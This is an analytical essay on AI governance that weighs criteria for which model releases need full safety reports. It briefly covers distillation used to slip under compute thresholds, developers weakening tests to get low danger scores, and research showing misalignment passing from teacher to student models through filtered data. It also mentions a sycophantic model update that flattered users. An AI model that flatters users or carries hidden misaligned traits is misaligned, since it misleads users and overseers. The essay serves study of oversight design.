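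OpenAI dealt with a similar pair of models more directly in November by covering GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol together in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The card includes sections on the tests OpenAI used to judge Critical capability in biology and cybersecurity. A joint card suits two models this close in ability because readers can compare them on the same tests and the developer has to describe its methods only once.

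For GPT-6.1 Sol, price matters more than the number of eligible users. According to Mint's *GPT-6.1 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra*, Plus subscribers could already use Astra in two of OpenAI's products for professional work and coding. Sol offered similar ability at a lower price to developers who run very large numbers of tasks. OpenAI recommends it for repeated and long-running work, where people are least likely to watch each step.

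### More computation on the same weights

A higher-effort version may reason for longer or work on several answers in parallel. It has the same weights as the documented model, so a developer can reasonably call it the same model. But it will usually be more capable, so the ordinary version's results set only a lower limit on what it can do.

OpenAI took the first view of o3-pro in June 2025. It wrote in the release notes that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3, and referred readers to the o3 system card for full safety details. This was probably adequate for the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which should be similar in both versions, but less adequate for dangerous capabilities, because a model with more time may solve problems that the ordinary version can't.

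According to its GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Pro separately only where the extra computation "could materially impact the relevant risks" or the safeguards needed. This saves effort on tests where extra computation makes little difference, but the developer has to predict which tests those are. Google has gone further with Deep Think, publishing a separate card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and later running most of its dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro in that mode.

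Higher-effort variants have become harder to separate from the base model because users can now choose the effort level themselves. OpenAI introduced a "max" setting with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the August 2026 version has an effort slider in ChatGPT. Publishing a separate system card for every slider position would make little sense.

For that August release, OpenAI tested capabilities at maximum effort and safety at the lowest. This makes sense because a model should be most capable when it has the most time to reason, and may be most likely to mishandle a harmful request when it has the least. If both assumptions hold, the two sets of tests also cover the effort levels in between. The assumption about safety is less certain, since a model that reasons for longer might also find more ways around a restriction. A developer could check this by repeating a few of the safety tests at maximum effort.

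### The same model with different safeguards

A developer can also sell one model in two versions with different safeguards, as Anthropic did in September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Outsiders may still treat such versions as separate models. Free Systems, a publisher that turns model cards into trading cards for comparing models, gives each version its own entry.

For a pair like this, the developer can report the same capability results for both versions if it measured them with the safeguards off. It needs separate results for refusals and jailbreaks, because a figure for the protected version is of very little use to users of the other one, and a reader who confuses the two could badly misjudge the risk.

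OpenAI's security programme, Daybreak, shows how much can depend on the type of safeguard. Ordinary users of GPT-5.6 Sol have filters that screen requests related to cybersecurity. Approved defenders in the "Daybreak Blue" tier get the same model without those filters. Members of "Daybreak Red" can also use GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version OpenAI trained further for security work. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports how often each version completed a set of sensitive requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting past a login system:

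| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on this test, because the model itself still refused nearly all the requests. Further training had a very large effect. The filters probably matter more for ordinary defensive work, which they sometimes block by mistake. Alex Goller, of the security company Illumio, welcomed the new tier because the people responding to July's attack on Hugging Face had been unable to use frontier models. Judging by these figures, a note on the missing filters might be enough for Daybreak Blue, but GPT-5.6-Cyber needs its own report.

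OpenAI published a separate system card with its next model of this kind, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, on 5 November 2026. The company says the model is better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities and is trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Customers can't infer either property from the general model's card.

### Distillation and compute thresholds

Distillation is difficult for laws that define a frontier model by its training compute. If the developer can see the probability that the large model (the "teacher") gives to each possible next token, it can train the small one (the "student") to reduce this quantity:

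loss = Σ p(x) × log(p(x) ÷ q(x))

Here p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The loss is zero when p and q are identical. A developer that has only the teacher's text can train the student on that text as ordinary examples. With either method, the student benefits from the computation that went into the teacher without repeating it.

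Suppose the developer of K, the hypothetical flagship, trained it with 2 × 10^26 operations, and K uses 500 billion parameters for each token. The developer now has K write two trillion tokens of text and trains K-mini, which has 30 billion parameters, on the result. Training K-mini takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^23 operations. Writing the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^24 in total. K-mini's official size then depends on what the developer has to count:

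| What counts | Total operations | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the American 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-mini's own training | 3.6 × 10^23 | No | No |
| Its training and the writing of the text | 2.4 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Both of these and K's training | 2.0 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The largest total is more than 500 times the smallest. California's definition doesn't mention distillation, so K-mini would probably fall far below the threshold. The developer would then not have to publish a transparency report for K-mini, even if it were nearly as good as K at hacking.

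A compressed model could be treated differently. If the developer made K smaller by storing its weights less precisely, the result would be a modified version of K, so K's original training would presumably count. Two equally capable small models could therefore fall on opposite sides of the line because the developer made them differently.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered a model distilled from such a model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The bill defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

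K-mini would probably still have escaped the bill. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $2 an hour, training K-mini costs about $500,000. Writing the text brings the total to roughly $3.3 million, still below the limit. The bill was right to trace a small model back to its source, but a fixed cost limit becomes easier to avoid as computing gets cheaper. Developers could also have disputed what counts as "similar or equivalent". Governor Hochul's 2026 rewrite brought the act closer to California's law, which has no such clause.

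One argument against detailed clauses like New York's is that they become outdated quickly. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends transparency duties as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. But a transparency law still has to define which models it covers, and a definition based only on compute is itself a prescriptive rule, one that distillation has made less accurate.

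### Whether safe behaviour survives

Distillation experiments suggest that a student model may inherit unwanted traits from its teacher and may also lose safety training it already had. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence with an obvious link to the trait and trained a student on the rest. With GPT-4.1 nano, the student named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60 percent of answers, up from 12 percent. A misaligned teacher also passed on its misalignment through numbers.

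The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student started from different base models, so it may not apply to every small model that learns from a large one. Where it does apply, a developer can't make a distilled model safe just by filtering harmful text out of the training data.

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou et al., 2025) found that the distilled models it tested performed worse on safety than the safety-trained models they were built from. DeepSeek had made them by training existing open models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. This training improved their reasoning, but the original models' safety results no longer applied to them.

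Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, applied five compression methods to three language models and measured eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. Storing each weight in 4 bits largely preserved the original model's behaviour. Going down to 3 bits made it significantly less trustworthy, as did pruning, which deletes weights, even when it removed only half of them. Tests of ordinary performance did not reveal all of the damage, so a developer that checks only whether a compressed model is still useful could miss some of the harm.

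## Proposed criteria for deciding which releases need a full report

Distillation and compression can change how a rule treats a model without changing the model much. This is a problem for most proposed criteria because each depends on one kind of fact, such as training compute, improvement over an older model or number of users.

In this comparison, a full report gives new test results on both dangerous capabilities and everyday behaviour for the released version. A short report covers only what differs from an earlier model. A full report need not be long. Google's 17-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro has two pages on safety evaluations, eight on frontier risks and half a page on external testing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

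In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics for advice on frontier AI policy. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), sorts possible thresholds by what they measure: the developer (its number of employees, for example), the cost of the model, the model's test results, or its impact on society. It recommends choosing the type of threshold that matches the purpose of the rule. For example, the threshold should be based on hacking tests if the rule is meant to prevent misuse of hacking skills, and on how widely people use the model if the rule is about large-scale disruption.

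They add some practical considerations, including how early a developer can know the figure, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Outside checking matters a great deal for safety reports. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, which led to widespread "null compliance". When a company publishes nothing under such a rule, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the rule or has concluded that the rule doesn't apply. They have the same problem when a system card is missing.

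### Training compute

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the fullest case for a training compute threshold. Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), were writing about regulation in general, not just published reports. They argue that compute tracks capability reasonably well, is easy to calculate, and is known before training starts. It is also hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute usually gets a worse model.

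Outsiders could in principle verify training compute too, since companies that rent out chips can see how many a customer uses. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, reaching the American threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 40,000 chips running for three months, which would be hard to hide from the data center's owner.

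One proposal is for regulators to use compute only as an "initial filter" to select models for closer scrutiny. Capability tests would then help decide which safeguards a model needs. GovAI's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports this approach and calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds should not be used alone. They also caution against the usual measures of company size, because a small company such as DeepSeek can build a highly influential model. California's SB 53, passed three months after they published these conclusions, nevertheless relies on compute and company revenue.

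A compute threshold is little help in deciding which updates need a full report. Writing before reasoning models greatly increased the compute used in post-training, Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent and developers do it so often that measuring it each time would be impractical. But they also cite research in which post-training improved models by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Even the low end of that range would have exceeded Anthropic's old fourfold threshold for new testing. If only pretraining counts, a developer could improve a model that much without changing its official compute figure.

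California also counts later training, so an update can put a model above the threshold. Once a model is above it, the threshold doesn't separate large updates from trivial ones. Bommasani and colleagues mention modified models only in a footnote, where they call it "essential" to address them but propose no test.

Companies may object that a fixed threshold eventually covers ordinary models. Heim and Koessler report that training compute has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds equals only about 20 months of growth. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites a projection of about 30 models above the American threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The drafters of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and warned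 that the EU threshold might soon no longer match that intended scope.

Regulators can change the compute threshold, but it isn't obvious whether they should raise or lower it. They would have a reason to raise it if models just above it turn out to be harmless. But better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it.

### Improvement over the baseline model

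Thomas Woodside essentially argued that GPT-4.1 should have had a system card because it was a large improvement. To turn this into a rule, someone has to choose the tests, the baseline and the size of improvement that would require a report.

The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, includes a proposal by outside experts to combine several benchmarks into one score. The weights would come from principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. The enforcement authority would choose a reference model to set the threshold, and a new model that passed it would count as having high-impact capabilities.

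The proposal is for classifying models under the EU's AI Act, but a regulator could adapt it to reports by using the developer's last fully evaluated model as the reference. The company would then no longer choose the tests and weights, which was the easiest way to bend a rule like Anthropic's. However, the benchmarks the study names cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and short programming problems. A score based on them could easily have missed GPT-5.4's large improvement in hacking, because its general ability improved only modestly.

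*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another study for the centre, covers changes in behaviour in either direction. A developer can measure these directly by comparing the original and modified models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions.

Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that averages hide. Suppose the hypothetical flagship K and an updated K both answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, but each gets 10 right that the other gets wrong. Their averages are identical, and they are both right or both wrong on 80 questions. Two unrelated models with 80 percent accuracy would agree in this way on about 68 questions by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). One can correct for this:

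agreement beyond chance = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

Perfect agreement would be 1, so a figure this low could mean that the update changed K considerably. It could also be noise, because language models often give different answers when asked the same question twice. To find out, the developer has to compare two runs of the old K. If they agree at 0.9, most of the difference comes from the update, but if they agree at 0.4, nearly all of it is noise. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on what can be inferred from AI tests, recommends that reports distinguish raw figures from those corrected for this noise.

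Direct measurement requires extensive testing of every update, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies that are easier to measure, such as the amount of computation or data used in fine-tuning. They call for experiments to test how well these proxies predict changes in behaviour. The results on emergent misalignment suggest that the amount of data, at least, may be a poor predictor.

Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for either method, because they regard that as a question of policy and law. They discuss a possible shortcut, in which the developer declares in advance which changes it expects to make and assesses them all at once. The EU already allows something like this for high-risk AI systems that keep learning after launch. But Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that could limit how far fine-tuning changes a large model's behaviour, and doubt that anyone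 will develop one soon.

Developers could fairly object that a behavioural test would also require reports on improvements. The October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant, for example, would have needed one because it made the model respond better to people in distress. But fixing one problem can cause another, and such a report could be short. A test limited to capability gains would take less work but would miss updates like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

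### Named risk domains

A rule could instead require a full report whenever a model becomes dangerous in one of several listed fields. METR's example *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) lists cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For cyberattacks and weapons, its test is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers or significantly increases the harm they could do. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) examines how such tests could inform classification under the EU's AI Act.

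This criterion fits the purpose of a report on catastrophic risk better than any other. A company that released a better translation model, for example, would not have to write about bioweapons. Bommasani and colleagues find thresholds based on risk evaluations promising but think it is still unclear which evaluations can be trusted enough to use. A developer that wants a low score can test a model with little computation, poor prompts or no tools, and the score alone won't show that the testing was weak.

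A more basic weakness is that the public would see reports only on models that reached the danger level. If a model stayed below it, nobody outside the company would know how close it came or whether the developer ran the tests at all. For example, the safety scores OpenAI published for GPT-4.1 did not cover dangerous capabilities. Developers could instead publish a few scores for every model and a full report only for those that reach a warning level.

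Developers sometimes object that detailed results could help attackers. Bommasani and colleagues answer that a company can publish general information about a risk without weakening security, especially if other models have already shown the same risk. Specific vulnerabilities need more care, and whoever can fix them should be told in advance. A hacking score normally counts as general information, but the prompt that produced a working exploit should be handled as a specific vulnerability.

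The rule also covers only risks in the listed domains. Lawmakers could add everyday harms such as sycophancy, but they would have to think of each one before it caused trouble.

### Access, tools and number of users

The harm a model can do also depends on how many people use it and what it can do on their behalf. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly. The paper focuses on risks such as bias, which matter in a widely used model even if it is far from the frontier. It proposes that developers above a certain size report their user numbers, which would be one factor in deciding whether a model poses systemic risk.

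European law already considers how many users a product has for related purposes. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the AI Act lets regulators consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users, and the Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with user numbers to cover the most widely used models.

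A model's audience is much easier to estimate before release when the model is an update to a popular product. OpenAI, for example, could estimate the audience for a new GPT-4o from the number of people already using ChatGPT. The usual objection, that nobody knows how many users a model will have until it is released, which is too late for a report at launch, is a good one mainly for a new product from a small company.

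Counting users is harder when businesses build on a model through an API, because the model's developer sees only one customer even if that customer's app has a million users. Developers of open models may have no user figures. A company could also divide its users among several slightly different snapshots so that none reached the threshold, unless the rule counted all versions sold under the same name.

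Some proposals focus on a change in access, regardless of the number of users. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended that the government set criteria for which powerful models should be tested before their developers make the weights widely available. The proposals focus on this step because a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, and can't stop users from removing the safeguards.

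New tools and uses can matter as much as new weights. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists changes to high-risk AI systems that matter for reassessment under EU law, including moving from "decision support" to "automated decision", entering a new setting, and changing how people supervise or stop the system. Letting a chatbot make payments is a similar change. But a rule about models may not cover it, because EU law does not clearly define where a model ends and the surrounding system begins (*Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, 2026).

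Small expansions of access can add up, just as small capability gains can, so a rule should compare the current audience with the audience at the time of the last report.

### The developer's own signals

Dominik Jurinčić's objection to how OpenAI marketed GPT-4.1 suggests that a developer should publish a full report if it gives a release a new name or version number, and a short one if it keeps the name but advertises an improvement.

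Anyone can apply this test on launch day by reading the announcement, so it requires almost no work from a regulator. It also makes it harder for a company to advertise a model as a major step forward and then tell critics that it is too minor to document.

Developers can fairly object that a model's name is marketing and has little to do with risk. A model may get a new number because it is cheaper or because a competitor has just launched something, so requiring a report for every new name would sometimes require one for a harmless change. A worse problem is that companies would have a reason to update models quietly under the old name, and customers already find those updates the hardest to follow. It is reasonable to require a report when a model gets a new name, as long as companies can't avoid a report by keeping the old one.

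Price is a less useful signal. A much lower price can add some risk by letting attackers afford more attempts. But companies also cut the price of unchanged models, and few people would want a new safety report for every price cut.

### The criteria applied to five releases

To compare the criteria, the table uses a specific test for each. These tests are illustrative, and different ones would change some of the answers. "Unclear" means that public information doesn't settle the question.

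| Criterion and test | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | GPT-4o, April 2025 update | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: full report above 10^26 operations | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Capability: full for a gain of 5 points on Epoch AI's index, or a clearly large gain on benchmarks, over the last fully documented model it succeeds; short for a smaller gain | Full | Full | Probably none | Short | Unclear |
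| Behaviour: full for a large measured change | Probably full | Unclear | Probably full | Full | Full |
| Risk domains: full if the model reaches a warning or danger level | Unclear | Full | Probably none | Full | Probably full |
| Users: full above 45 million a month | Unclear | Probably full | Full | Probably full | Unclear |
| Access: full if the developer opens the model to a much larger group or adds powerful tools | Full in May 2025 | Full on 29 March 2025 | None | Probably none | Probably none |
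| Signals: full for a new name or number, short for advertised improvements under the old name | Full | Full | Short | Full | Full |

Outsiders can't use the compute threshold to decide any of the five cases, because developers rarely publish the figures. The threshold therefore works much better in a law that lets regulators inspect company records than in a voluntary pledge. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 would probably cover GPT-5.2, since Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-5 was more than six times that.

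Under the capability test, GPT-4.1 needs a full report only if the baseline is GPT-4o. If OpenAI could use o1 as the baseline instead, it would have to publish little or nothing. The same problem arises with GPT-6.1 Sol, whose baseline could be either GPT-6 Sol or the stronger GPT-6 Astra.

Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental is the easiest case. Four criteria clearly require a full report on it, and none clearly exempts it. The "experimental" label does not affect any of the tests. But under the access test, Google would not have had to publish the report until it opened the model to free users, four days after the first release.

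The criteria give the most sharply different results for the April GPT-4o update. Only the behaviour and user tests would have required a full report, and OpenAI could have applied the behaviour test only if it had measured sycophancy. The user test would have required a report whatever OpenAI knew, but it would also have required one for nearly every small change to ChatGPT's default model. Most of those reports would have repeated earlier findings on weapons and hacking.

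A capability criterion based on general ability would have required only a short report for GPT-5.2, less than OpenAI published. OpenAI could then have skipped the tests that revealed weaker resistance to jailbreaks and more invented answers.

Only the signals test gives outsiders a definite answer in every case. It would have required full reports on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on launch day, and at least a short one on the GPT-4o update. But a short report covering only the advertised improvements would have missed the updated model's tendency to flatter users.

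### Tiered reports

Since every criterion misses something, one alternative is for developers to document every release instead of choosing between a full report and nothing. The amount of documentation would depend on what had changed and how much could go wrong.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* gives the principle that an update "reopens" only the parts of the evidence that it changes. A developer can keep its task definitions, scoring methods and findings about unchanged components, but it needs new evidence about the model's outputs if the model has changed materially. How much to retest should depend on the stakes and on how opaque the change is. By this standard, a reworded system prompt that the company publishes in full needs less testing than a retrained model of the same apparent quality, because outsiders can at least read the prompt. Even when releases come quickly,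 evidence about an old model doesn't apply to a new one "by default".

Tiers can also depend on the kind of release. *Deployment Guidance*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and other organisations, treats research releases as a separate category that can include demonstrations and fine-tuned versions of existing models. One of its questions is whether commercial use would require significant further work. Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental would have been hard to classify as a research release, since anyone with the app could use it for ordinary tasks immediately.

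Under a tiered system, a company will tend to choose the lowest tier it can defend. A rule could limit this by using public facts to set a minimum tier. For example, a new version number might require at least a short report with a standard set of test results, and reaching a warning level in any risk domain might require a full report. Companies that document little now would have more work to do. OpenAI and Anthropic already run many automated tests on each new model, so most of their added work would be publishing the results.

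### A short explanation when no full report appears

A lighter alternative would let the company decide but require it to explain its choice. Part of Steven Adler's complaint about GPT-4.1 was that OpenAI had not been clear about abandoning an earlier commitment. A useful explanation would fit on one page and name the rule the company applied, the baseline model, the tests it ran on the new version and the results it carried over.

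If companies had to explain why a release lacked a full report, OpenAI would have had to do more than state that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model." It would have had to specify whether it meant frontier in the relative or absolute sense, which model it had compared GPT-4.1 with, and whether it had tested for dangerous capabilities. Critics could then have argued about the actual reason. Requiring an explanation would also solve the problem of null compliance, because a company that published neither a report nor an explanation would always be in violation.

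Each explanation gives critics and lawyers something to quote, which may worry companies. But so does a system card, and a company that has made a reasonable decision should be able to defend it. The more serious risk is that companies will copy the same paragraph from one release to the next. Requiring each explanation to name the baseline and list the tests would make this harder, since both change over time.

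The list of tests would have been the most useful part of an explanation for the GPT-4o update, because it would have shown that there were no tests for sycophancy. An outsider might have noticed this, though probably not in the few days the update was live.

### Periodic reports on all deployed models

A company can avoid arguments about individual releases by reporting at regular intervals on everything it offers, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports. This works well for small changes that add up, and for old models that become more dangerous as users find better ways to prompt them.

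Periodic reporting works badly for short-lived versions. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was available for about five days. If a report covers only the models available on one date every six months, the chance that the date falls within those five days is 5 ÷ 182, or less than 3 percent, assuming the update could have come at any time. For the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lasted six weeks, the chance is about 23 percent. A periodic report should therefore cover every version that the public could use since the last report, including withdrawn ones. Even then, it would usually come too late for people deciding whether to use a new model.

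In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, worries that SB 53's quarterly summaries of internal risks will become "a mere administrative formality", because large developers must file them even when nothing has changed. For an unchanged model, one sentence confirming that the earlier assessment still applies might be enough, and it would have some value because the company has to check before writing it. But the foundation is right that reports are of little use if nobody analyses them.

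### An outside body that decides

All these schemes leave at least the first decision to the company that wants to release the model, but several proposals would give someone else a role. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes that governments keep a central database of frontier models and that developers report every qualifying model to it before public deployment. An official could then compare a new entry with the previous one and ask for a full report. In the EU, a scientific panel can already alert regulators to models that may pose systemic risk, even if they fall below the numerical thresholds.

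The United States has tried a looser version. According to Mondaq, a recent executive order by President Trump set up a voluntary scheme for "frontier models" without giving a compute figure, and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models to include. The definition can therefore change as quickly as the technology, but a company can't tell from the text alone whether its next model is covered.

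Developers' strongest objection is delay. If a company releases a model every few weeks, a committee that takes a month to decide would always be behind. An agency could reduce the delay by ruling on whole categories in advance. For instance, it could rule that a cheaper variant needs only a short report if it scores no higher than the larger model on a fixed set of tests. Governments may also lack the expertise to make these decisions. Bommasani and colleagues received more than 60 comments on their draft, and several commenters doubted California's capacity to regulate AI or pointed out how immature the field of outside evaluation still is.

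*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a compromise. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. According to the report, the choice of which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will affect how California manages risk for years. The report also warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave society exposed. These risks are a reason to choose criteria that officials can revise.

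Auditors could check companies' decisions after launch, without delaying releases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that public transparency alone can't be enough, because many important details are confidential and take expertise to interpret. Independent auditors could see that material and publish their conclusions, as they do in other industries.

An auditor could review a random sample of releases instead of every one. Suppose a company decides in one year that 40 updates need no full report, and 4 of those decisions are wrong. An auditor who examines 10 of the decisions at random has about a 70 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. But the auditor can recognise a mistake only if the company has written down a definite test. If the standard is "significantly more capable", the auditor might be unable to show that any decision was wrong, even after examining all 40.
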